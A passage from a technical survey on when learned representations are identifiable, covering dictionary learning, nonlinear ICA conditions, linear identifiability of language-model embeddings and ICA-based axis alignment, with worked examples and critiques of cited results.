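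Most guarantees for commonly used methods are still local. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says that alternating minimisation converges to the correct solution "at least locally". *Imaging with super-resolution in changing random media* (2025) notes that existing methods for general dictionaries have no guarantee without a good starting point. For sparse autoencoders, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) claims the first proof that a training algorithm recovers every feature, but the proof assumes data drawn from the paper's own statistical model. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) leaves convergence rates and sample sizes to future work.

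*Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts from a random direction. It selects the fraction 1/m of the data points with the largest inner products with that direction, averages them, rescales the average to length one, and repeats with the result as the new direction. In a simulation with 300 perpendicular atoms and k = 3, the best cosine with a true atom rose from between 0.15 and 0.30 to at least 0.90 in two steps, and then to 0.988.

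The proof assumes that the atoms are perpendicular, the coefficients are 0 or 1, and every possible support of size k appears exactly once in the data. Suppose the current direction is closer to a₁ than to a₂. If a selected point contains a₂ but not a₁, replacing a₂ with a₁ gives another data point whose inner product with the current direction is at least as large. So the selected points contain a₁ at least as often as a₂, and the next average keeps the atoms in the same order. The leading atom's advantage also grows, and if m is large enough, every selected point very probably contains that atom after three steps. About m log m random starts then recover the whole dictionary. For m = 500, that is 3,107 starts, and an experiment with only 1% of the possible data points needed 3,235.

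Christie and colleagues have no theorem for overcomplete dictionaries, but in their simulations their method recovered all 300 atoms in as few as 30 dimensions. The ordinary alternating method they compared it with usually failed from random starts, even when the true atoms were perpendicular. Sun and colleagues got a more encouraging result on photographs, but their algorithm forced the dictionary's atoms to be perpendicular at every step.

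The proof does not need random signs, so it suits features that are either on or off. But its swapping argument fails for hierarchies, because replacing "animal" with "elephant" in a text about a dog would require a text with an elephant and no animal, and no such text exists.

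## What can be recovered when the mixture is nonlinear?

Every theorem so far assumes that the mixing function g is linear, which is false for photographs. Linear ICA recovers the latents from their independence, provided that at most one is Gaussian. If g can be any smooth invertible function, independence is no longer enough, so each theorem below adds another assumption.

### Independent but meaningless components

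Any two observed variables with a smooth joint density can be transformed into two independent variables. For a data point (x₁, x₂), let u₁ be the probability that the first variable is at most x₁, and let u₂ be the probability that the second is at most x₂ given that the first equals x₁. Whatever the value of x₁, u₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so u₁ and u₂ are independent. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Darmois gave a construction of this kind in 1952. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing is unrestricted.

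Suppose the true latents z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. When z₁ + z₂ is at most 1, the construction gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and u₂ = z₂/(z₁ + z₂). The latents (0.2, 0.4) become (0.18, 0.67), and (0.4, 0.2) become (0.18, 0.33). Here u₁ encodes the total and u₂ encodes z₂'s share of it, yet u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform, like the true latents. Comon's theorem identifies z₁ and z₂ in this linear mixture only because it excludes nonlinear alternatives.

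u₁ is x₁ on a different scale, so any observed variable could count as an independent component, a conclusion that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Assuming non-Gaussian latents does not help, because applying a function to u₁ alone can give it any distribution.

A second example keeps the latents' distribution the same. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussians with variance one, and rotate each point around the origin by 45 degrees times its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71), (2, 0) moves to (0, 2) and (4, 0) moves to (−4, 0). Like an ordinary rotation, this map leaves the joint density unchanged, so the new latents are also independent Gaussians with variance one. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes similar maps for other distributions, which convert each latent to a Gaussian, rotate the result and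 convert it back.

Locatello and colleagues (2019) applied this to variational autoencoders (VAEs) in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A VAE learns an encoder that maps data to latents and a decoder that maps latents to data, and it usually assumes independent Gaussian latents. Researchers had proposed several variants intended to give each meaningful factor its own latent, which is called disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues proved that for two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets, and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. The random seed and the training settings mattered more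 than the choice of method.

### Labels that change the latents

Suppose each data point has a label u, such as the time or place of a recording. The latents are independent given u, and their distributions change with u while the mixing stays the same. A rival model must therefore fit the data under every label with a single mixing. The twist above keeps the latents independent when both have variance one, but would make them dependent under a label that gives z₁ a variance of 4.

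With Gaussian latents, the whole proof takes only a little algebra. Let the mean and variance of each of d latents depend on u. The log density of z_i given u is then a_i(u)z_i − b_i(u)z_i² plus a constant. In terms of the data x = g(z), the log density is

log p(x | u) = Σ_i [a_i(u)z_i − b_i(u)z_i²] + c(u) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse of g. This last term contains everything unknown about how the mixing stretches space, but it does not depend on u. Subtracting the equation for a baseline label u = 0 removes it:

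log p(x | u) − log p(x | 0) = Σ_i [α_i(u)z_i − β_i(u)z_i²] + γ(u).

Here α_i(u), β_i(u) and γ(u) are the changes in a_i, b_i and c from the baseline. Now suppose a rival mixing with latents z′ of the same kind fits the data equally well. The left-hand side depends only on the data, so the rival's right-hand side must have the same value. Each label gives one linear equation relating the 2d quantities z_i and z_i² to the quantities z′_j and z′_j². If 2d labels besides the baseline have linearly independent coefficients, we can solve these equations, which gives

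z₁ = Σ_j (p_j z′_j + q_j z′_j²) + r,

and z₁² is also a weighted sum of the z′_j and z′_j² plus a constant. But squaring the formula for z₁ produces the terms q_j² z′_j⁴ and, once every q_j is zero, 2p_j p_k z′_j z′_k. No such terms appear in the second formula, so every q_j must be zero and only one p_j can be nonzero. Hence z₁ is a rescaled and shifted copy of a single z′_j. The same holds for every other latent, so only order, sign, scale and shift remain ambiguous.

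For ten latents this takes 21 labels, and the labels' effects on the latents must differ in more than overall scale. If each label just multiplies every latent's variance by the same factor, a rotation of the latents can't be detected.

Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, applies this idea by cutting a time series into segments and training a network to predict which segment a data point came from. The optimal classifier computes the log density differences above, up to a constant. If only the variances change between segments, the network's last hidden layer therefore contains the z_i² up to a linear mixture. Linear ICA can separate the z_i² if the variances fluctuate independently, but the signs of the z_i can't be recovered.

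*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to many other families of distributions and to noisy data. In the paper's identifiable VAE, the latents' distribution depends on the label. In general, the theorem guarantees recovery of certain functions of the latents, here z_i and z_i², up to a linear map. Separating the individual latents requires further conditions.

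### How many data points?

These proofs assume that the density under each label is known exactly. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credits Lyu and Fu (2022) with the first finite-sample result for this setting, in which the excess loss falls like 1/√n with n data points. Jiang claims a faster rate and a matching lower bound. According to Jiang, reaching an average correlation of 1 − ε with the true latents requires about d/(ε²Δ) data points, where Δ measures how much the latents' distribution differs between labels.

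There are good reasons to doubt this claim. Jiang defines Δ as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two labels, and the theorem requires only that Δ be positive. Suppose two Gaussian latents both have variance 1 under the first label and variance 4 under the second. Then Δ is about 0.64, but rotating the latents changes neither distribution, so no amount of data can identify them. The error in the proof seems to be the assumption that a positive Δ makes the loss curve upwards in every direction around the solution.

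The experiments don't support the predicted rate either. Going from 500 to 10,000 data points should cut the error by 78%, but the best of 15 training set-ups had a fitted exponent of −0.0014, a cut of only 0.4%. In one experiment, 5,000 data points were reportedly enough for an error of 0.10 with ten latents, but another with the same Δ and the same amount of data had errors between 0.53 and 0.65. Jiang blames imperfect optimisation for the flat error curve. That may be part of the explanation, but the precision experiment also used only five labels for ten latents, far fewer than the 21 in the Gaussian proof. It is still largely unknown how much data nonlinear ICA needs.

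### Pairs of similar data points

Pairs of related data points, such as two crops of one photograph, can take the place of labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to pick out a data point's true partner from among random alternatives. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) assumes that the latents are uniform on a sphere and that the probability of a pair (z, z′) is proportional to exp(κ z·z′), so partners tend to be close together.

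With unlimited alternatives, the best score for a pair is the log of the ratio of its probability as a true pair to its probability as a random pair. Here, that equals κ z·z′ plus a constant. The encoder computes its score from the inner product of the two representations, so if the scales match, it must preserve inner products between latents. It can therefore only rotate or reflect them.

That rotation cannot be removed, since neither the sphere nor the pairs have a preferred direction. Another version of the theorem replaces the sphere with a bounded region such as a box and lets the pair probability depend on |z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + …. Only reorderings, sign changes and shifts preserve this distance, so the individual latents can be recovered up to these changes.

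The theorem's assumption about pairs is strong because it requires every latent to vary in a known way. Cropping a photograph or changing its colours changes some latents a lot but leaves others fixed, such as whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Zhou and Klindt (2026) also object in *Complete or Sparse* that latents on a sphere cannot be sparse.

### Rigid mixings

Another approach needs only unlabelled data but restricts the mixing. Horan and colleagues (2021), in *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume that g preserves small distances, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. Flattening the data then recovers the latents up to a rotation and a shift, and linear ICA finds the rotation if at most one latent is Gaussian.

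Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, asked how far this restriction can be relaxed. Conformal mixings preserve angles but can stretch different regions by different amounts. With three or more latents, they are identifiable up to order, sign, shift and one common scale if at most one latent is Gaussian and the densities meet mild conditions. For two latents, Buchholz and colleagues prove the same if each latent has a bounded range and a density bounded away from zero and infinity on that range.

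A conformal map between spaces of the same dimension is barely nonlinear if that dimension is three or more. By Liouville's theorem, it can only shift, rotate and rescale, perhaps after an inversion that divides each vector by its squared length. With ten latents, 66 numbers are enough to specify any such map. The class of conformal maps is much richer when the data have more dimensions than the latents, as images usually do.

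Independent mechanism analysis uses a weaker condition, that changing different latents moves the data in perpendicular directions. Polar coordinates satisfy it even though they stretch space unevenly. But the condition does not always identify the latents. Suppose data are spread uniformly over a globe, with latitude and longitude as the latents. Tilting the globe gives a new latitude and longitude that are still independent and still meet the condition, but the new latitude depends on both old latents. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that typical ones are identifiable. They prove only that if the mixing is known near the edge of the latents' range, it cannot be smoothly deformed elsewhere while still meeting the condition and producing the same data distribution. Other mixings that cannot be reached by such a deformation might still do both.

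This condition may help explain why unsupervised VAEs often find meaningful latents despite Locatello and colleagues' theorem. Buchholz and colleagues cite several papers showing that VAE training favours perpendicular directions, so the learned decoder is not an arbitrary function.

Assuming only that the mixing function preserves volume is not enough to recover the latents. Buchholz and colleagues compare volume-preserving functions to stirring an incompressible fluid, and show that even when the latents' distribution is known, other such functions can explain the same data with different latents. With ten latents, preserving volume puts only one constraint on the derivatives at each point, while preserving angles puts 54.

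### Sparse mixings

Sparsity can also apply to the mixing instead of the latents. Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each observed variable depends on only some of the latents. They also require each latent to be the only one shared by some set of observed variables. With three latents, for example, this condition holds if the first observed variable depends on z₁ and z₂, the second on z₁ and z₃, and the third on z₂ and z₃. Only z₁ affects both of the first two variables, and the other two pairs single out z₂ and z₃ in the same way.

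Among the mixings that fit the data, the method chooses one with as few dependencies as possible. If the dependencies also vary enough across the data, the method recovers the latents up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each latent separately. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports has the same form, with data points in place of observed variables.

Images can easily violate the assumption. If lighting affects every pixel, any pixels that share another latent also share the lighting, so the assumption fails for every latent except lighting. Instead of requiring zeros, Nguyen and Fu (2025) require the latents to affect the observations in sufficiently varied ways, but according to *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026), this method needs many more observed variables than latents.

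### Kinks in the mixing or in the latents

Kivva and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models Without Auxiliary Information*, assume that the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it applies a fixed matrix and shift within each of several regions. ReLU networks, whose units set negative values to zero, compute such functions.

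If only one piece of the decoder produces the data in some small region, the data's density there matches part of a Gaussian mixture. The density of a Gaussian mixture equals its Taylor series, so its values in any small region determine the rest. Two models that fit the data must therefore have the same latent distribution up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If the latents are also independent mixtures, Kivva and colleagues show that they can be recovered up to order, scale and shift, with each Gaussian in the mixture acting as a hidden label.

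Their theorem for recovering the decoder requires that different latents never give the same data point. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, drops this requirement and allows decoders with jumps, but needs three other conditions:

- No two combinations of a decoder piece and a mixture component produce the same Gaussian in the data.
- Every piece has a boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops contributing.
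- No affine map other than the identity leaves the latent mixture unchanged.

The decoder x = |z| shows that recovery can fail without the second condition. Let z come from a Gaussian centred at 1 with probability 0.4 and from one centred at 5 with probability 0.6, both with variance one. Moving the first centre to −1 gives exactly the same distribution of x. But the centres are now six apart instead of four, with the variances unchanged, so no shift or change of scale turns one mixture into the other. Both pieces of the decoder stop contributing at x = 0, and no boundary separates them.

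Under the three conditions, the data determine the latent distribution and the decoder up to a single affine map. With an extra condition on the mixture components, only the order, scale and shift of the latent variables remain undetermined. If the decoder is allowed to be discontinuous, randomly chosen parameters satisfy the three conditions with probability one. Wu only conjectures this for continuous decoders, including ordinary ReLU networks.

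Recovery takes far more data when the mixture is close to having a symmetry. In one family of examples from Wu, the number of data points needed to tell the true decoder from a rival rises from 29 to 29,211 as the mixture's distance from having a symmetry falls from 0.64 to 0.02.

Manring and Huang reverse the roles, with kinks in the latents' density and a smooth mixing. The log density of a Laplace variable is −|z| plus a constant, at unit scale, with a kink at zero. They assume that the mixing and its inverse are real analytic, which means that they equal their Taylor series near every point. Let h be the map from the true latents to a rival's latents, both independent with this density. The change-of-variables formula gives

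Σ_i |h_i(z)| − Σ_i |z_i| = log |det J_h(z)|.

The right-hand side has no kinks, so the kinks on the left must cancel. Each term |z_j| has a kink where z_j = 0, and only a term |h_i(z)| with a kink along the same surface can cancel it. So each surface z_j = 0 must also be a surface h_i = 0 for some i. Comparing Taylor series on either side of that surface then shows that h_i = ±z_j, so only order and sign remain ambiguous.

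In simulations with 15 latents and 5,000 data points, the average correlation between the estimated and true latents was 0.965 for Laplace latents and 0.514 for Gaussian ones. With five latents and 10,000 data points, the correlation was 0.944 for networks with smooth tanh units and 0.143 for networks with leaky ReLU units, which have a kink.

Laplace latents cut off at ±2 also satisfy the theorem's conditions, but their average correlation was only 0.484. Manring and Huang explain that on a bounded range, analytic functions can come arbitrarily close to any smooth counterexample, so a finite data set may not rule it out. They say ordinary Laplace latents avoid this problem because their range is unlimited. That is doubtful, because only about two in a billion values lie more than 20 scale units from the centre, so any realistic sample also falls within a bounded range. Besides the theorem,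 the limited size of the networks or how training proceeds may also help explain the good results.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the distribution of one latent and leaves the others unchanged, as when a laboratory alters the activity of a single gene. If the latents are independent, we can take the difference between the log densities of the data before and after an intervention on z₁. The derivative term cancels, as in the proof for labels, and so do the terms for every latent except z₁. Only a function of z₁ remains, and in a rival model the same difference is a function of z₁′ alone. If the intervention changes the shape of the density enough that the difference is nowhere flat as a function of either latent, z₁ and z₁′ must be functions of each other.

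Intervening on all but one of the latents is enough to recover them, because independence then determines the last one up to an invertible function of itself. For ten latents, this takes nine interventional data sets plus the baseline. Intervening on all but two is not enough. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the two remaining latents are Gaussian with equal variance, so rotating them changes none of the data sets.

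Latents are harder to separate when they influence one another, because the difference in log densities then also depends on the direct causes of z₁. An intervention may therefore identify z₁ only in combination with those causes. Interventions that cut a latent off from its causes can remove this ambiguity.

### Fewer dimensions than latents

All the theorems above assume that the data have at least as many dimensions as there are latents, which rules out superposition. Manring and Huang say that sparse autoencoders fall outside their theory for this reason. Zhou and Klindt keep an invertible mixing from latents to data but allow the learned representation to have fewer dimensions. They study classifiers for labels whose log probabilities are linear in the latents, which the next section covers in more detail.

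In the theorem, the labels depend on a certain number of independent linear measurements of the latents. If the representation has at least that many dimensions, the part of it that the classifier uses is linear in the latents. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a test with eight measurements, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at eight and ten.

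The latents can still far outnumber the measurements. If 100 latents affect the labels through only 20 measurements, the representation Az loses 80 dimensions of information. But if each z is k-sparse and the spark of the true measurement matrix exceeds 2k, the learned matrix A has the same spark, and each Az has only one k-sparse code. Zhou and Klindt call this the first identifiability result for nonlinear ICA with fewer dimensions than latents. But computing the code requires knowing A, and finding A from the representations alone is the linear dictionary-learning problem, with the same conditions on supports and signs.

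Another proven result covers complete codes, which have one neuron per latent. Suppose the latents are nonnegative and have exponential distributions that vary with the label, and the neurons' activations are nonnegative with a fixed variance within each class. Then, among the most accurate classifiers, those with the smallest average squared activation give each latent its own neuron. Complete codes can therefore make single neurons meaningful, while sparse codes with fewer dimensions than latents need a further decoding step.

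### Which assumptions can be tested?

Independence alone cannot be tested in the nonlinear case, because Darmois's construction produces independent components from any smooth density. The extra assumptions can sometimes be tested, because they limit which data a model can fit.

| Assumption | Data needed | Remaining ambiguity | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian latents that vary with a label | 2d + 1 suitable labels | order, sign, scale, shift | independence under every label; variety of the fitted distributions |
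| Pairs on a sphere | pairs with known variation | rotation or reflection | distribution of the fitted pairs |
| Mixing that preserves small distances | unlabelled | order, sign, shift | curvature of the data |
| Sparse mixing | unlabelled | order, a function of each latent | dependencies in the fitted mixing |
| Piecewise-affine mixing of Gaussian mixtures | unlabelled | affine map, or order, scale and shift | symmetries and boundaries of the fitted model |
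| Analytic mixing of Laplace latents | unlabelled | order and sign | almost none |
| Interventions on independent latents | d − 1 interventions and a baseline | a function of each latent | independence of the density differences |

With enough labels, most data sets have no single mixing that makes the latents independent under every label, so a failed fit is evidence against the independence assumption. We can also use the fitted model to check whether the labels are varied enough. If its coefficients are linearly independent, the proof still works with the true and fitted models swapped, as long as the true model belongs to the assumed family.

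The check for interventions can be done without fitting the latents. A classifier can estimate the difference in log density between each intervention and the baseline. If the latents are independent and each intervention affects a different one, these differences must be mutually independent in the baseline data. The assumption that the mixing preserves small distances can be tested from the geometry of the data, because no such mixing can turn a flat range of latents into data that lie on a sphere.

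Wu's three conditions partly carry over from the true model to the fitted one, so one can look for symmetries in the fitted mixture and sample points on either side of its boundaries. But a good fit is only weak evidence that the true mixing is piecewise affine or analytic, because both kinds of function can approximate almost any mixing. Manring and Huang point out that a theorem for such a class gives no guarantee when the true mixing lies outside it. Relying on such a theorem therefore requires some prior knowledge of the real process.

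Without such knowledge, researchers can still retrain a model and compare the results. Manring and Huang fitted ten models to the daily returns of 15 companies' shares. The average correlation between models was 0.871 with Laplace latents and 0.516 with Gaussian latents. We would expect the lower figure because of the rotation problem with Gaussian latents. The higher figure doesn't show that the Laplace models found the real causes of price movements, and linear ICA might have been just as stable, since share returns have heavy tails.

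## What does training by prediction determine about a network's representations?

Most large networks are trained to predict. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a classifier predicts a label. This training limits which representations the networks can end up with, even though, unlike the methods of the previous section, it isn't designed to reconstruct the latents behind the data.

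### Equal predictions force a linear relation

Let f(x) be the vector that a network computes for an input x in its last hidden layer, called the embedding. The network also stores a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. The probability it gives to y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, ordinary classifiers and some contrastive methods all have this form.

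Suppose a second model, with embedding f′ and unembedding g′ in the same number of dimensions d, gives exactly the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of y by that of a reference output y₀ removes the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

For d outputs y, let G be the matrix with columns g(y) − g(y₀), and let G′ be the corresponding matrix for g′. The equations become Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x). If G and G′ are invertible, then f(x) = Mf′(x) for every input, with M = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀ. This is linear identifiability, a form of statistical identifiability that treats representations as equivalent if they differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof assumes nothing about how the data were generated.

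The diversity condition requires G and G′ to be invertible, which takes at least d + 1 outputs. The smallest GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. A classifier with ten labels and a 512-dimensional embedding fails the condition, because ten labels give at most nine independent differences. Roeder and colleagues note that random initial weights satisfy the condition with probability one if there are enough outputs. This rules out exact dependence among the differences, but they can still be nearly dependent. The inverse of Gᵀ can then turn tiny discrepancies between two models' probabilities into large discrepancies between their embeddings.

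### The part of the embedding that predictions ignore

In the ten-label classifier, any component of f(x) perpendicular to all nine differences does not affect the probabilities. It can be any function of the input, however nonlinear, and can differ between two runs that make identical predictions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that this is the only extra freedom. They drop the diversity condition and let the two models' embeddings differ in dimension. If the models assign equal probabilities, an invertible linear map still connects the parts of their embeddings that affect those probabilities. These parts have the same dimension, because each dimension equals the rank of the same table of log-ratios of the probabilities, with one row per input and one column per output.

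The result helps explain why language models share certain linear patterns. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". The components of these differences that affect predictions are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. Every model that makes the same predictions therefore shares this pattern.

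A similar result holds for linear probes. A linear probe might use a text's embedding to predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" if the question came next. Among models with the same probabilities, either all or none have such a probe that uses only the part of the embedding that affects predictions. The theorem doesn't determine which.

It also requires two models to make exactly equal predictions, which trained models would do only if both matched the true distribution. No model of this form can match the distribution of real text, because the model gives every token a positive probability and some sequences never occur.

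In practice, the relation is approximate. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations as correlated as possible. The last layers were much more correlated across models than the earlier layers. Small image models also became more similar with longer training, more data and greater width.

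### A linear map does not single out features

Consider two models with two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens, a, b and c. The unembeddings of a, b and c are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the second. If a text has embedding (2, 1) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second, both models give the tokens scores of 0, 2 and 1, so they make the same predictions.

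The first coordinate is the log-ratio of b to a in the first model and of b to c in the second. Neither is more correct, so linear identifiability does not pick out any individual direction as a feature. It doesn't preserve angles either, since the unembeddings of b and c are perpendicular in the first model but 45 degrees apart in the second.

If two models' representations are related by f′(x) = M⁻¹f(x) for an invertible matrix M, and f(x) = Dz for a dictionary D and a sparse code z, then f′(x) = (M⁻¹D)z. The second model therefore has the same sparse codes with a different dictionary. The two dictionaries have the same spark, because an invertible map preserves linear dependence, but their coherence can differ. A recovery theorem that requires low coherence might therefore cover one model and not the other, even when their predictions are identical.

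### Nearly equal predictions can hide large differences

Trained models never agree exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models with nearly equal predictions can have representations that are far from linearly related. The paper measures the gap between the models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are true.

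Their construction rearranges labels, and four are enough to show how. In the first model, the unembeddings lie on a circle of radius ρ, with "car" at 0 degrees, "truck" at 90, "ship" at 180 and "horse" at 270. Each picture's embedding has length one and points towards its label. A second model swaps the positions of ship and horse, moving both the unembeddings and the embeddings. No linear map connects the two sets of embeddings, because one that keeps car and truck in place must also keep ship opposite car, and the second model puts ship opposite truck.

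Both models give the correct label the same probability and differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong labels. As ρ grows, the embeddings do not change, but the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.0005 at ρ = 10.

At ρ = 10, given a picture of a ship, the first model assigns "truck" 22,000 times the probability of "car", and the second model does the reverse. This difference adds little to the KL divergence, because each model gives both labels a probability below 1 in 20,000. But the proof of linear identifiability uses these ratios. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew, yet the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001.

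They also found that trained classifiers can arrange the same labels differently from one run to the next. They trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the two runs was only 0.55.

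This pair shows that similar performance does not guarantee similar embeddings. That is a weaker point than the theorem, which the pair does not illustrate because its KL divergence was about 1.1. Two dimensions are also an extreme case, since each cluster on a circle has only two neighbours.

Even in a language model, the loss on a text can leave most of that text's embedding weakly constrained. If the embedding has 768 dimensions and only 20 tokens are plausible after the text, then for given unembeddings the loss strongly constrains only 19 of those dimensions. Similar texts may help to fix the others, because a network can't choose each embedding separately, but the theorems don't take this into account.

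Nielsen and colleagues propose another distance, under which models with close output distributions also have similar representations. For each label, one takes the log probabilities from both models, rescales them by how much the label's log-ratio varies across inputs, and measures how much their difference varies. The distance is the largest such value over the labels, together with similar terms that swap the roles of inputs and labels, so an improbable label counts as much as a likely one.

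If this distance is at most ε, a measure of how far the representations are from being linearly equivalent is at most 2dε, where d is their dimension. The measure equals 1 for completely dissimilar representations, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 in two dimensions and 0.00065 in 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, too large for the bound to be informative. The bound is probably loose, since in simulations wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, even at distances where the bound was uninformative.

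### Hidden layers

Interpretability researchers often study earlier layers, where several nonlinear layers separate the representation from the output. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to these layers. Let r map the input to a hidden layer and s map that layer to the output, so the network computes s(r(x)). Suppose training determines the output, as it does with squared error and unlimited data, because the best output for each input is the average target. Two ideal runs, one with maps r and s and the other with r′ and s′, then satisfy s(r(x)) = s′(r′(x)).

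If s and s′ preserve distances, two inputs are the same distance apart in the hidden layer in both runs, because each distance equals the one measured along the outputs. Only a rigid motion, which combines rotations, reflections and shifts, preserves all distances, so the two hidden layers match up to a rigid motion.

Real layers distort distances. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the hidden representations match, up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most c√(2L + L²), where c does not depend on L. Because of the square root, even a small distortion can permit a much larger error relative to c. A distortion of 1% allows an error of up to 0.14c, and 10% allows up to 0.46c.

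The condition fails completely if later layers discard information, since two different activations then produce the same output. The discarded part can vary freely between runs, like the ignored component of f(x) above. This seriously limits how well the result applies to classifiers, which benefit from discarding whatever doesn't affect the label. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but argue that common regularisation methods push networks towards satisfying it. In autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, they varied the distortion by changing the slope of the activation function for negative inputs. Pairs of runs agreed more closely when the distortion was smaller, as the theorem predicts.

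### Using ICA to choose the axes

When embeddings are determined only up to a rigid motion, their rotation is still unknown. ICA can remove this ambiguity, as it does for linear mixtures. If an invertible linear map turns one run's embeddings into another's, whitening and ICA find the same axes in both, apart from order and sign. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the runs match to within ε before this step, the mismatch afterwards is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the covariance and on the measure of non-Gaussianity.

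This argument requires only that ICA have a clear optimum. Without independent latents, the axes are still reproducible but not guaranteed to match the true latents. To recover the true latents, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, that the map from latents to data nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

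They tested how closely the representations of separately trained models agree. The table gives the average remaining distance between the two models' representations, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair of models | Reordering only | Best rigid motion | Best linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoder for images | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
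| ResNet-18 classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The rigid and linear fits use matching inputs from both models, while ICA processes each model separately. ICA achieves 59% of the best rigid motion's improvement for the autoencoder, but only 25% for Pythia. The best linear map between the language models leaves 60% of the mismatch that remains after reordering alone, so Nelson and colleagues' description of this alignment as excellent seems generous. On these figures, the ICA axes of a small language model are not closely reproducible.

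The evidence that the axes are meaningful is better for images. On four image data sets with known latents, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA scored an average of 0.65 on a measure of how closely each coordinate tracks a single latent, while a β-VAE, which is designed for disentanglement, scored 0.59. The comparison used the known latents to choose each method's settings, which is impossible when the latents are unknown, as they are in ordinary data.

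Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They used the resulting coordinates to predict whether an experiment had altered a particular gene, with classifiers that split on one coordinate at a time. ICA gave better predictions than a random rotation for all six genes. Its advantage over whitening alone was small, 0.004 to 0.025 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

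### When do classifiers encode the true latents?

The proof of linear identifiability can also relate a representation to the true latents z, if the true process has the same form as the model. Suppose the log-ratio of any two labels' probabilities is a linear function of z, plus a constant. Then z can replace the second model's embedding in the proof. With enough varied labels, this gives f(x) = Mz plus a constant vector, so a classifier encodes the latents linearly without access to them. Zhou and Klindt's results in the previous section rest on the same assumption.

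The assumption holds, for example, if the latents in each class are Gaussian, with means that differ between classes and a covariance that doesn't. The squared terms then cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving only linear ones. The assumption fails for a label such as "the object is near the middle of the picture", whose probability depends on the squared distance from the middle. A classifier for that label doesn't need to represent which side the object is on.

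*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), by Reizinger and colleagues, aims to connect learned representations to the true latents in this stronger sense, for training with the usual log loss. Nelson and colleagues consider its assumptions about the data strong. They also note that a linear readout could decode concepts in the paper's test on real photographs, but that the test did not show that individual coordinates matched individual concepts.

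### Concepts behind the next token

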